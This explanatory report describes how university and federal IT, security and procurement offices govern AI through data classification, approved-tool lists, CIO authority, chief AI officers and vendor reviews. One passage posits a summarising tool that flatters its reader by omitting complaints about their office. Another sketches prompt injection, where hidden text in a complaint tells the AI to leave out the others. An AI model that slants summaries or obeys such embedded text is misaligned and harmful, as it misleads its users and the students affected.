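# How IT, security and procurement offices set AI policy in universities and government agencies

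## What does it mean for an IT or security office to govern AI?

Universities and government agencies mostly use artificial intelligence built by others. They buy it, sign up for it, or get it as part of software they already own. The offices that run networks, protect data, buy software and check contracts make much of the daily decisions about these systems. These offices existed long before the AI systems did, and few of them set out to write AI policy. But they decide whether a particular person may use a particular product with particular information, and that decision serves as the AI policy for the person asking.

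### A request to summarise student complaints

Suppose a staff member at Wesleyan University, a small liberal-arts university in Connecticut, has two hundred student complaints to read and wants an AI tool to summarise them. This is a common use of AI. For *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed 1,960 people who work in the sector in autumn 2025, and 61% reported using AI to summarise long documents or meetings.

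The staff member first has to know what kind of information the complaints contain. Most institutions settle this by data classification, which sorts information into levels, each with its own handling rules. Wesleyan University's *Data Classification Policy*, adopted in August 2024, has three levels. Restricted data is information the university has a legal, contractual or regulatory duty to protect, such as Social Security numbers, health records and anything covered by FERPA, the US law on student records. Sensitive data is information the university protects by choice, such as internal emails. Everything else is Public, but staff must treat information as Sensitive if they cannot tell whether it is Public or Sensitive.

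FERPA covers information that relates directly to a student and that the institution keeps, so a file of complaints with names attached would normally be Restricted at Wesleyan. Staff there may share Restricted data only with people who have a legitimate need for it, and with outsiders, including AI companies, only under a written agreement about security controls. Without such an agreement, the staff member cannot paste in the complaints unless the chief information security officer (CISO) approves an exception in writing and renews it every year. Universities set these levels themselves. Wichita State University's *Data Sensitivity Classification* puts FERPA records in a class called Private and keeps Restricted for highly sensitive information, so the same complaints could be classed as Private there.

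The staff member's other question is whether the university has cleared the tool for data of that level. An approved tool is an AI product that the institution has reviewed and permits for stated levels of data, and many universities publish a list. On the University of Waterloo's *AI tools* page, an "Approved" product has a formal contract and has passed an information risk assessment and, when required, a privacy assessment. Staff may use it with confidential and restricted data if they have the necessary permissions. A product "reviewed for limited use" has no contract, and staff may give it only data that its source has already made public. The page also has a class for "problematic" products. A staff member at Waterloo could not use a limited-use tool for the complaint, however good its summaries were. Waterloo's published criteria for approval cover information risk, privacy and the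 contract, but not how faithfully the tool summarises a complaint, though a reviewer may well notice a bad summary.

Wesleyan University lists its Generative AI Usage Policy on its technology services *Policies* page, alongside rules on refurbished hardware, desktop support and Zoom retention.

### The offices and their earlier work

The information technology (IT) office, usually headed by a chief information officer (CIO), runs accounts, email, networks and the help desk. Information security, under the chief information security officer (CISO), protects what the IT office runs. When Wesleyan University advertised for a CISO in 2025, the post reported to the CIO. The duties included setting security policy, creating the framework for classifying information, managing incidents, dealing with auditors and serving as the university's data protection officer. Candidates needed to know several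 laws, nearly all about handling data, covering student records, health, finance and European privacy. The advertisement does not mention AI. The security programme's stated purpose is to safeguard the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of information, a standard phrase in the profession that means keeping secrets protected, records unaltered and systems running.

Procurement offices manage how an organisation chooses, contracts for and pays for outside products, and they have long experience comparing suppliers and negotiating terms. Procurement and IT often act as a single approval point for software. BYU-Idaho's *Approved Tools* page directs all AI and software requests to the IT Help Center, and staff may not spend university money on AI tools without going through it. Privacy offices look after personal information. At Simon Fraser University in Canada, the privacy programme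 assesses software that incorporates AI for the risk of improper disclosure or use of personal and confidential information. Lawyers read the contracts and interpret the statutes. At Wesleyan, legal counsel also joins the CISO, the CIO, the president's cabinet and the trustees in deciding how much risk the university will accept.

These offices already had acceptable-use policies, which set out what people may do with an organisation's computers, accounts and data. UConn's *Acceptable Use, Information Technology* (2012), which the University of Connecticut approved in its current form in March 2026, names the IT department and the CISO as its owner and applies to every user of the university's technology. Illinois Wesleyan University's *Acceptable Use* (2023) treats access to the university's technology as a privilege. Such policies also reach beyond the institution's own machines. The *Technology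 Acceptable Use Policy* of Wesleyan University, which is unrelated to Illinois Wesleyan, applies to the use of university systems even on a privately owned computer.

IT and security offices did not need new powers to regulate generative AI when it appeared, because they could treat it as another information system. The University of Waterloo's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence use*, for example, states that all existing university policies apply to AI as they do to any other system.

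### Governing in practice and holding formal authority

An office governs AI in practice when it decides which systems are available, who can use them, what data they can be used with, and what counts as a violation. It can do this even if no one has named it the university's authority on AI.

The rules are often very specific. SFU's list of assessed applications has a column for authorised uses and another for who may use each one. The University of Chicago's *Approved and Restricted AI Tools* page lists Microsoft's Copilot as approved up to the high protection level, but Copilot inside the data-analysis product Power BI Pro only up to the low one. Southern Methodist University's *Using AI Tools with University Data* matches classes of data to approved tools and warns that approvals may change as products and contracts do. The University of Delaware's *Directive for Appropriate Use of Generative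 Artificial Intelligence Tools and Services* requires users to use only approved generative AI, and the university may deactivate a tool that does not conform. *Understanding How University Guidelines Address Privacy and Security Issues of Generative AI* (2025) examines university guidelines from several countries and observes that those from IT and security offices emphasise technical compliance and risk management.

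Formal authority is the recognised right to make AI policy, such as that held by a president, governing board or committee. EDUCAUSE asked which units have decision-making authority over AI rules for work. Of respondents, 59% named institution-wide leadership, 53% IT, 38% an AI governance unit or committee, and 29% a data governance unit. Only 9% named human resources, which writes most other rules about work. Respondents could evidently name more than one unit, and they gave their impressions rather than consulting charters. Still, about half see IT as having formal authority over AI rules as well as doing the work.

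*2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026) reports that only 55% of campus technology chiefs sit on their president's or chancellor's leadership council. The figure is rough because only 130 people answered, 6% of those invited.

The gap between formal authority and practical control is most visible where policy is missing. The IT office at Waterloo issued its guidance while the university was still working on its AI policy, so anyone who wanted to use university data with an unvetted tool in the meantime had the IT office's caution to go by. This may be common. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 46% of respondents knew of no policy or guideline on using AI at work. Among cybersecurity and privacy professionals, who would be likely to know, the figure was 30%. EDUCAUSE takes this as a sign that many institutions have no such policy, which seems right, although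 some respondents may have missed one.

An office can also have an AI policy but make no decision under it. Lavinda (2026), a chemist, describes one such case in *After the Award*. Lavinda had won a free 25-seat AI workspace for a research group at a US university. University policy required faculty to contact IT before acquiring even free AI products, and promised that vendor management would route the request for validation. Lavinda asked whether the group could use the workspace, limited the request to public or non-restricted scientific information, and asked what approval was needed. The system generated a ticket. Eighteen days later, nobody had replied, asked for documents or named a person who would decide. This is one firsthand account, and Lavinda does not claim that the university refused or that anyone acted badly. But a researcher who follows the rules cannot start without approval,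 so the lack of a reply had the same effect as a refusal, and no one had to justify it.

Written policy often leaves that gap open. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and tested each university's set against 15 scenarios, for 75 cases in all. The scenarios covered three stages: AI that assists a person, AI that takes on a bounded task, and AI that acts with standing authority of its own. A case counted as resolved only if the documents led to an accountable decision, with someone empowered to make it and a process an affected person could follow. Six cases were resolved outright, and 14 more were resolved because a named authority had criteria and a route for review. The other 55 had no determinate answer. The documents resolved 16 of the 25 cases at the first stage, four at the second and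 none at the third. In all 50 cases where the gap was in authority, the documents named a responsible role, but only in generic terms and without adequate criteria or process.

Poudyal coded every case alone and looked only at public documents, so the result describes what universities have written down and leaves open what their staff would do. That is the point at which practical governance takes over. If the documents do not settle who decides, the decision tends to go to whoever controls the account, the licence or the purchase order. (This last step is an inference; Poudyal did not study it.)

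The office's practical control is also limited to the tools that pass through it. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 56% of respondents had done work with AI tools that their institution did not provide. Some of that use is allowed. BYU-Idaho, for example, lets people use other tools with publicly available data. The rest is shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge.

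### Alignment, security and accuracy

Even if the data is classified, the tool is approved and the contract is signed, the staff member with the complaints could receive a clear, courteous summary that leaves out most of the complaints about their own office. This could happen if the tool's training rewarded summaries that readers liked, since readers tend to like summaries that do not criticise them. The same tool could still list every complaint about that office if a colleague asked it to.

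This is a failure of alignment. An aligned AI system pursues what its users and overseers intend, including when nobody is checking. The staff member wanted a fair account of what students were unhappy about. The tool produced something that would please its reader, and people noticed the difference only because of the colleague's question.

The example involves no security breach, since no attacker got in and no data got out. It isn't quite an accuracy problem either. A more capable tool would be less likely to confuse two halls of residence with similar names or invent a complaint, but the tool in the example could already find the complaints, as the colleague's request showed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes alignment from ability. It calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends,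 even though it may still fail because its abilities fall short. The scare quotes are in the original, and the word describes which way a system's behaviour tends, without requiring that the system have wishes.

The categories overlap. One of the complaints could contain hidden text instructing any AI system that reads it to leave out the others. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. The staff member would see the same symptom, an incomplete summary, but an attacker would have caused it, so the case would belong to the security office.

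Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society. *Foundational Challenges* considers only the developer's intentions to keep its discussion simple, but the difference matters to a university. A product can do exactly what its maker wants and still serve the university badly, for instance if the maker wants people to enjoy using it and the university wants it to tell them the truth about their complaints.

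Security offices are aware of this problem. *Use artificial intelligence intelligently*, from the University of Toronto's information security office, warns that AI systems may invent sources to better satisfy a query, or "skew, bias or interpret results" to suit the user's expectations. This is very close to what happens in the complaint summary. The warning comes under a heading about incorrect results, and the office's remedy is for users to check the output carefully before relying on it. That leaves the problem to the user, who in this example is the person least likely to look for missing criticism.

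### The deployer's stake

Almost every university and agency in this position is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system built by someone else. The term comes from law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines a deployer as any person or body, including public authorities and agencies, that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. A university can also become a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name.

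A deployer does not train the model and usually cannot change it, but alignment is still partly its concern because it chooses how the model is used. It assigns the tool to read complaints and decides which records the tool can access, who acts on the output, and whether anyone compares the summaries with the originals. A slanted summary can harm the students, who did not choose the product. The European Commission's *Recital 13*, an explanatory passage attached to the AI Act, makes the general point that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer.

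A deployer also cannot assume that the provider has already found every problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how and why models behave as they do is often difficult to predict, "even for developers", and warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. It adds that risks also come from a model's interaction with organisations and institutions. The slanted summary is a small example. It appears only when the reader has a stake in what the documents contain, so a developer testing the tool on public documents might never see it. The university, unlike the developer, knows who its readers are. The risk is greater with AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing files with limited supervision, because a tool that answers the complaints can do harm before anyone has read a summary.

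When IT, security and procurement offices govern AI, which problems do they catch, and which do they miss? Toronto's guideline is one reason to test the assumption that offices built to protect data will overlook how a system behaves.

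## How did these offices come to hold the authority?

A few IT offices govern AI because the head of the institution gave them that power in writing. In US federal agencies, the power often came with the job of chief AI officer. The White House told every agency to name one, and many picked someone who already ran their technology or data. In many other places, nobody decided who should govern AI. Staff and students began using ChatGPT, and the decisions fell to the IT and security offices because they already had a procedure for reviewing new software.

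How an office got its authority affects how far that authority reaches and who can overrule it.

### A written grant at the University of Kentucky

The University of Kentucky's *Information Technology Resources, Information Security and Privacy* (2026), a draft regulation dated 30 October 2026, would give the Enterprise CIO very broad written authority. The president, acting through the executive vice president for finance and administration, would delegate authority to the CIO, who would oversee all the university's technology. The CIO would set the requirements for access, appropriate use and security, and write the policies that put them into effect. The regulation would apply to every college and department, and to students, faculty, staff, contractors and visitors wherever they are.

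The reach of the CIO's rules depends heavily on the definition of "University technology resources". It covers software, accounts, devices, licences, networks and data, including university data that someone opens on a personal device. A lecturer who pastes a university spreadsheet into a chatbot on a home laptop would therefore come under the rules, even though the university owns neither the laptop nor the chatbot.

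Under Kentucky's draft, the CIO could write the university's AI policy, apply it and investigate breaches. The draft allows the CIO to write policies that evaluate how new technologies, including AI, affect the university's operations. If the staff member with two hundred student complaints worked there, the CIO would decide how sensitive the complaints are, because the draft authorises the CIO to categorise data. The CIO would also set the process for approving the summarising tool, and the IT department would coordinate any purchase with Procurement Services. If a colleague reported the staff member for using the wrong tool, the CIO could investigate, and a staff member who refused to cooperate could lose access or face discipline under the employee code.

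Under the draft, the CIO's policies would also cover "access by other computing systems and artificial intelligence," along with user accounts and terms of use. That wording could include an AI agent that logs in to university systems by itself.

The draft does not mention the provost (usually a university's chief academic officer), the general counsel, the privacy officer, or any faculty body or teaching office. Faculty appear only as users. The CIO and the vice president for research would jointly run compliance with export control laws, which restrict the transfer of certain technology and technical data to foreign people and countries. The vice president would have primary responsibility for research activities. The draft has no similar arrangement for sharing authority over teaching or over AI in general.

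This silence doesn't prove that the CIO would act alone. A technology regulation needn't list everyone with a say over the curriculum, and other university rules may cover that. The text is also still a draft, and under it the CIO "may" create AI policies, which leaves room for consultation. The CIO's authority is broad enough to cover how an AI system behaves. For example, the CIO could test whether a summarising tool plays down criticism as part of evaluating its impact. But the draft doesn't require such a test, and its detailed duties concern access, data, incidents and misuse.

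### Chief AI officers who already had a job

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to carry it out, first required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. OMB is the White House office that sets management rules for agencies. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford white paper, that the memorandum asked for officers with enough expertise to set the job apart from ordinary data or IT work. The memorandum also let agencies give the job to an existing senior official, such as the CIO, and gave them 60 days to choose.

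By 20 October 2024, Wang and colleagues could find publicly named chief AI officers at 80 of 266 agencies. Of those 80 officers, 71 (89%) also held another post of some kind. CIOs made up 29% of the 80 and chief data officers 15%, together a little under half.

The officers Wang and colleagues interviewed gave practical reasons for appointing insiders. Deadlines were tight, money was short, and an insider already knew the agency's systems, data and uses of AI. One said organisations may resist creating another senior post. Officers at larger agencies saw the case for a full-time appointment, because AI work and enquiries from Congress and the press were taking up time they needed for their other job. Some of the others thought a small agency might not have enough AI work to fill a full-time post.

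Most appointees had substantial experience in areas such as IT, cybersecurity and data governance, but few had worked in roles focused on AI. One interviewee felt that the council of chief AI officers had too little knowledge of AI. Several said that people did not understand how AI differs from the software that agencies were used to. Only the Justice Department appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs.

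President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration kept the chief AI officers, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. The current requirement comes from M-25-21, a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which gives the head of each agency 60 days to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer. It again allows agencies to choose an existing CIO, chief data officer or chief technology officer, provided that the person has "significant expertise in AI". The memorandum sets a minimum grade for the post but no measure of expertise.

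Later rosters show a similar pattern. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, identified 17 chief AI officers in 2025, five of whom were also CIOs. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, covers 25 agencies and names an official at 18 of them. Ten of the 18 also hold a technology or data post. Four are CIOs, at Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services and the Federal Trade Commission, four hold data posts, and two are chief technology officers. The three counts cover different sets of agencies, so they don't show a trend. The 2026 roster relies on LinkedIn profiles and older compliance plans for some entries.

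The roster lists the chief AI officer as unknown at six agencies, and two of those cases show how closely the job can be tied to one person. Homeland Security and Housing and Urban Development each had one official serving as both CIO and chief AI officer. Both officials have left and been replaced as CIO, but it is unclear whether the new CIOs also took on the AI job. At the Commerce Department, the two posts have stayed together. An earlier roster, GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*, lists a chief AI officer there who was also acting CIO and had previously been the department's CISO. The current chief AI officer is also the CIO.

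The federal CIO, Greg Barbaccia, also served as chief AI officer. When he announced his departure in July 2026, an OMB spokesperson praised his work as "Federal CIO and Chief AI Officer" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, a Brookings study of 27 former chief AI officers, found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had, which suggests that the post does not turn its holders into a separate profession.

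M-25-21 requires the largest agencies to have an AI governance board, chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board must represent IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Procurement staff and the people who run AI in the agency's own programmes must attend only "when relevant". The standing seats therefore go mostly to offices that check and control, although the seats for civil rights and civil liberties bring in concerns that a security review would not normally cover.

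M-25-21 also separates the security authorisation of an information system from the decision whether to accept the risk of using AI for a particular purpose. It encourages agencies to leave the second decision to an official who is accountable for the results of the work. On paper, then, the CISO's approval does not settle whether an agency should use AI to sort benefit claims. The two decisions are harder to keep separate where one person is both CIO and chief AI officer.

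Under the memorandum, a chief AI officer must both "champion" the agency's AI goals and oversee the rules on high-impact AI, meaning AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, argues that the Trump administration has concentrated on speeding up adoption, and that this may produce uneven results across agencies. A CIO who takes the job therefore comes under pressure to approve tools, although people usually expect an IT office to be cautious.

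### The change from "AI" to "SI"

Several of these officials now have a different title. President Trump's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals, the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other documents that are not statutes, but agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts. The president's science and technology adviser had 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence to put before Congress.

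For now, SI has the same legal meaning that AI had. The order uses the statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This is confusing, because AI companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. A federal chief SI officer is in charge of ordinary chatbots and document search, as the chief AI officer was.

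Agencies have followed the order unevenly. According to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, a State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. The Department of War went further and renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Its existing programmes and contracts continue under the new name. In GovCIO Media's October roster, officials at the Treasury, Health and Human Services, NASA and the Federal Trade Commission had SI in their titles, while most others still had AI.

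Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" in use at several departments in early December, sometimes on the same web page. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The rebrand has not changed anyone's authority, but it makes more work for the offices that handle forms. Dickey points out that vendor questionnaires, contracts and internal policies will go on using "AI" while federal material uses "SI", so staff will have to work out when the two terms mean the same systems.

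### The offices with a procedure ready

Where nobody delegated authority over AI, the usual explanation is that IT and security offices got it by default. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they were the only offices with a way to review software, a budget for it and the means to stop people using it.

The guidance at the University of Texas at Austin supports much of this account, and its revision history shows how the rules grew. The university first published it on 20 July 2023. The early wording barred people from giving ChatGPT any personal, confidential or sensitive information unless a university contract protected it. In September 2024 the university replaced this with a reference to a matrix that lists AI tools and the kinds of university data each may receive. Two months later it added procurement requirements and removed a line about a pending ChatGPT contract, because the contract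 was now in place. The guidance relies throughout on the university's data classification standard and acceptable-use policy. Each version made the use of non-public data depend on a contract, which a philosophy department, for example, could not have provided.

Federal agencies also relied on existing structures. M-25-21 directs them to use existing tools and processes for AI governance wherever possible, to avoid adding bureaucracy. Under the earlier memorandum, Wang and colleagues found that 37 of the 42 agencies with published compliance plans mentioned an internal AI governance body, and some agencies had repurposed existing oversight structures for it. To prevent leaks of sensitive data, the Social Security Administration blocked most employees from outside generative AI services, a step that requires control of the network, which legal and personnel offices do not have.

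The State Department instead required a person to review everything that generative AI produced, whoever the audience was, to make sure it was accurate and appropriate. An office can write a rule like that without any special technical power, but it needs supervisors who will enforce it.

Money is a weaker part of the explanation. These offices had budgets for software, but few received much for governing AI. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of agencies had not specifically asked Congress for AI funding for 2025. Apart from the Defense Department, those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 for the chief AI officer's staff and operations. In higher education, EdScoop's *Higher education is warming up to AI, new survey shows* reports that only 2% of respondents to EDUCAUSE's 2025 study of AI knew of new funding sources for AI projects. In the 2026 survey by Flaherty and Custer, 55%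 of campus technology chiefs named skills and staff capacity among the main limits on what AI had achieved at their institution. The offices got the work because they had a procedure for it, and they then had to apply that procedure to far more than before with much the same staff.

Others could enforce rules too. Instructors already set the rules for coursework and could penalise students who broke them. At UT Austin, the Center for Teaching and Learning gives the guidance on AI in teaching. The guidance on the security office's site refers readers to it, and on student work rules out only what instructors do not permit. Personnel offices could already discipline staff for careless work, with or without AI. But none of these others had a way to see or stop a piece of software.

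At UT Austin, too, the Information Security Office wrote the guidance jointly with other offices, in this case Legal Affairs, University Compliance Services and the Business Contracts Office. Questions about appropriate use go to the security office, so it probably has the most say from day to day. All four offices exist to protect the university from legal, financial or technical harm, and faculty members may not see much difference between them.

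Their guidance also goes beyond protecting data. The offices tell people not to use AI tools for recruitment or personnel decisions, grading, legal advice or unpublished research. The label on these restrictions, "Non-Public Output", suggests that the concern was confidentiality. Even so, the restrictions keep AI out of some of the decisions where a slanted answer would do the most harm to a student or a job applicant. They also reach well into academic work, since grading is normally up to the instructor.

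### Who leads AI strategy

Surveys suggest that authority over AI strategy is often spread across several groups or left informal, rather than held by IT alone. In the EDUCAUSE study that EdScoop reported, 22% of respondents had an institution-wide AI strategy, while 55% said that colleges and departments were rolling out strategy ad hoc. When Flaherty and Custer asked technology chiefs how their institutions govern AI, a third described a collaborative arrangement among several groups, 24% called governance fragmented, and 19% had no formal process. Only 13% described it as centralised, and 10% said that departments decide for themselves.

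The respondents would benefit most from saying that IT runs things, but few said anything close to it. Even a centralised arrangement might be centred on the president's office rather than IT. The sample was small, so differences of a few points mean little. But 43% described governance as fragmented or absent, and whoever has practical control tends to fill that kind of gap.

Just over half of technology chiefs (55%) sit on the president's or chancellor's council. Of those who do, 72% said that leaders use their knowledge "very much" in technology decisions, compared with 45% of those without a seat. Seats are more common at public institutions (62%) than at private non-profit ones (48%). The overall share was 59% in 2025, so the arrival of AI has not obviously put more technology chiefs on the council, though a difference that small could be chance. Among all technology chiefs, 87% said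 that effective channels exist between IT and academic affairs on key policy issues.

### Where "de facto governor" fits

The phrase "de facto governor", meaning someone in charge in practice but not by title, best fits a CIO or CISO when the institution has no settled AI policy, the information is not public, and the tool needs a contract or a university login. All three conditions hold for the complaint summary at many universities. The phrase also suits an official at a small federal agency who runs the network and reports on the agency's AI, although that official has formal authority over AI too.

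It overstates IT's authority over coursework, where instructors decide, and over work with public information, which many universities let people put into any tool they like. It is also misleading about strategy. An IT office can refuse a tool, but the president and deans may still decide what the university wants from AI, and faculty bodies and committees may have a say.

At Kentucky the phrase would be wrong for a different reason. If the university adopts the draft, its CIO will have formal authority over technology, including AI. That would concentrate a great deal of power in one post, but it would also make clear who holds it. Lavinda, the chemist whose request for an AI workspace went unanswered, could not find out who was supposed to decide. Under Kentucky's draft, a researcher would at least know which official to write to, though the draft sets no deadline for a reply.

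## How does buying software decide which AI people can use?

A staff member who wants a new AI tool usually has to file a request for their employer to buy it, and anyone who handles the purchase can stop the tool or narrow its use. Before anyone can log in, the security office reviews the product, often from the supplier's answers to a standard questionnaire. Procurement staff and lawyers then agree a contract, and the IT office puts the tool on its approved list. A year or more later, someone decides whether to renew.

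Few organisations designed their software purchasing process for AI. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in IT or innovation departments. The employees repeatedly said that AI had to go through the same purchasing procedures as desktop computers and school buses. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they depended on what they could buy or get for free.

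### The request

Suppose no approved tool at the university can take the two hundred student complaints, and the staff member asks for one that can. The request normally goes to IT as a help-desk ticket that gives the product's name, its purpose and the kind of data involved. The head of the department decides whether the tool is worth paying for. IT decides whether the university already owns something suitable and whether the request needs a full review.

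IT's power over software purchases varies a lot. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, every employee had to open a ticket and start an IT review before buying new software. In another, departments such as the police and the schools had long run their own affairs and did not have to consult IT.

A large purchase normally needs a competition. The cities studied tended to follow six common steps, from stating the need, through suppliers' proposals and a contract, to using the product. The main document is a request for proposals, in which the city sets out what it wants. In one past IT purchase that a procurement specialist showed the researchers, ten evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the supplier's team, then met to choose three suppliers for live demonstrations. Some cities, but not all, put every contract to the city council,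 which gives the public a chance to object.

### The security review and the HECVAT

The security office decides whether the product protects information well enough for the proposed use. It relies heavily on information from the supplier, which many US universities collect on the same form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). The form is a spreadsheet in which suppliers describe their own security, privacy, accessibility and legal compliance. University staff developed it with EDUCAUSE, Internet2 and REN-ISAC, three organisations that serve higher education. The current version is 4.1.6, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* page. Universities can use and adapt it for free.

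A supplier fills in the form for a product and can send the same file to every university that asks. The University of Massachusetts encourages AI suppliers to keep a completed copy ready to speed up contracts. Universities could once look up completed forms in a shared index, but EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* explains that the index closed in July 2025 because many forms were out of date.

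The supplier first answers eight questions, numbered REQU-01 to REQU-08, on a sheet headed START HERE. These answers determine which other sheets the supplier must complete. University staff then work in separate evaluation sheets, one for the institution as a whole, one for high-risk questions and one for a privacy analyst.

EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* explains how the toolkit scores suppliers. The volunteers who wrote the questions chose a compliant answer for each one. A supplier's score rises when its answer matches and falls when it doesn't, and some questions carry more weight than others. Reviewers can overrule the volunteers on any answer, change a question's weight, mark a question "non-negotiable", or leave out a whole category that doesn't apply, such as card payments. Open-ended answers don't count until reviewers have judged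 them. Many institutions read the score much as they would a student's grade.

The same completed form can pass at one university and fail at another. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* tells suppliers that a score is incomplete until the institution has weighed the answers against its own policies and tolerance for risk. If a product carries little risk or handles minimal data, EDUCAUSE suggests that reviewers may need only the questions marked critical.

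Version 4 of the HECVAT, released in February 2025, added questions on AI. It also added privacy questions written by volunteers from a group of chief privacy officers, according to Campus Technology's *Educause HECVAT Vendor Assessment Tool Gets an Upgrade* (2025). SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these forms, counts 321 questions in its guide *HECVAT 4.0*, including 32 on AI and 69 on privacy. The AI questions appear only if the supplier says the product has AI features or will have them within 12 months. The supplier then has to say whether the product uses machine learning, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or both, and gets further questions to match.

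Several of the AI questions are about data. Suppliers must disclose whether they train their models on what customers type or upload. For the complaints, the answer would settle whether a student's account of a bad tutor might influence a model that other customers use. Suppliers must also explain whether they can trace sensitive data and remove it from training sets and from a system's memory. Finally, they must show that they log the AI's activity in enough detail to investigate an incident. Such a log might let the university work out which complaints the tool had opened.

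Other questions cover control, including whether the customer can switch off the AI features, which would let the university buy a complaints database without using its summariser. Suppliers of language models must also describe when a person has to approve a sensitive or high-impact action, and what limits they place on the other software a model can trigger. These limits matter if the summariser can also send email, because a mistaken summary could then lead to two hundred mistaken replies.

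These topics cover much more than keeping data secret, and a university that reads the answers closely will learn something about how much harm the tool could do. It will learn less about whether the summaries are fair, since most of the questions are about the arrangements around the model. The questions also differ in weight. HECVAT Pro's *AI Feature Control and Opt-Out Options*, another commercial guide, lists the question on switching AI off as AIGN-02, with "standard" importance and a weight of 5 out of 10 in version 4.1.0, so a reviewer who reads only the critical questions would miss it.

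Reviewers also need to know which answers are good enough. A privacy manager in one of the cities told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks suppliers for performance figures but cannot tell which ones are acceptable. Some universities are trying AI to help read suppliers' answers. In August, EDUCAUSE (2026) held a webinar on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and draft follow-up questions, and on which parts of the review people should still do. The presenters included the chief information security officer of the California State University system.

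### The contract, the approved list and the renewal

Procurement staff and lawyers settle the price, the length of the contract, who owns the data and who pays if something goes wrong. All seven cities in the study had their own templates for IT contracts, with terms such as minimum security standards and city ownership of the data. The details can matter later, as one city found when it was struggling to reach its supplier and discovered that the contract allowed it only five support calls.

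The cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a product behind the supplier's paywall. Employees in three roles told Johnson and colleagues that, when harms came to light after a system was in use, they regretted how they had negotiated the contract. The cities often did not renegotiate. It is harder to settle whether a contract could limit a model's behaviour than to settle price or data terms.

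After the contract is signed, the IT or security office decides who gets an account and what data the tool may receive, and adds the tool to the approved list. Most staff see only this list, so when a tool is missing, they can't tell whether the security office rejected it, the price was too high or nobody asked for it.

At renewal, the department that pays and the procurement office decide whether to keep the product. The security office can ask the supplier to complete a new questionnaire, which is worth doing because the product may have changed. GovRAMP, which runs a security programme for suppliers to state and local governments, advises buyers to ask its AI questions at first purchase and throughout the relationship. The questions include whether the product currently uses AI, which features use it, and who built the model.

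### FedRAMP, the federal counterpart

US federal agencies share security reviews through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration runs. It covers cloud services (software that runs on a supplier's computers), which include most commercial chatbots. On the programme's long-standing route, an accredited outside assessor tests the service against a list of security controls. The list is longer for more sensitive information, with levels called low, moderate and high. Other agencies can then reuse the assessment, and a 2022 law requires them to presume that it is adequate.

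An assessor's test is stronger evidence than a HECVAT, which the supplier fills in itself. But a FedRAMP authorisation doesn't oblige any agency to use the service. An official at each agency decides whether to use it with that agency's information.

In 2025 FedRAMP opened a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written documents, and gave priority to chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. A federal employee's choice of chatbot therefore depends partly on which suppliers have gone through the programme. FedRAMP still assesses security, so an agency that wants to know whether a chatbot summarises complaints fairly has to check for itself.

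### Purchases that skip the steps

Most advice on buying AI responsibly assumes a formal competition, but Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities get most of their AI in other ways. They based this on interviews with employees, not on a count of purchases. Their sample leaned towards large cities, and the interviews ended in mid-2024. Still, employees in one city after another described the same few ways of getting AI.

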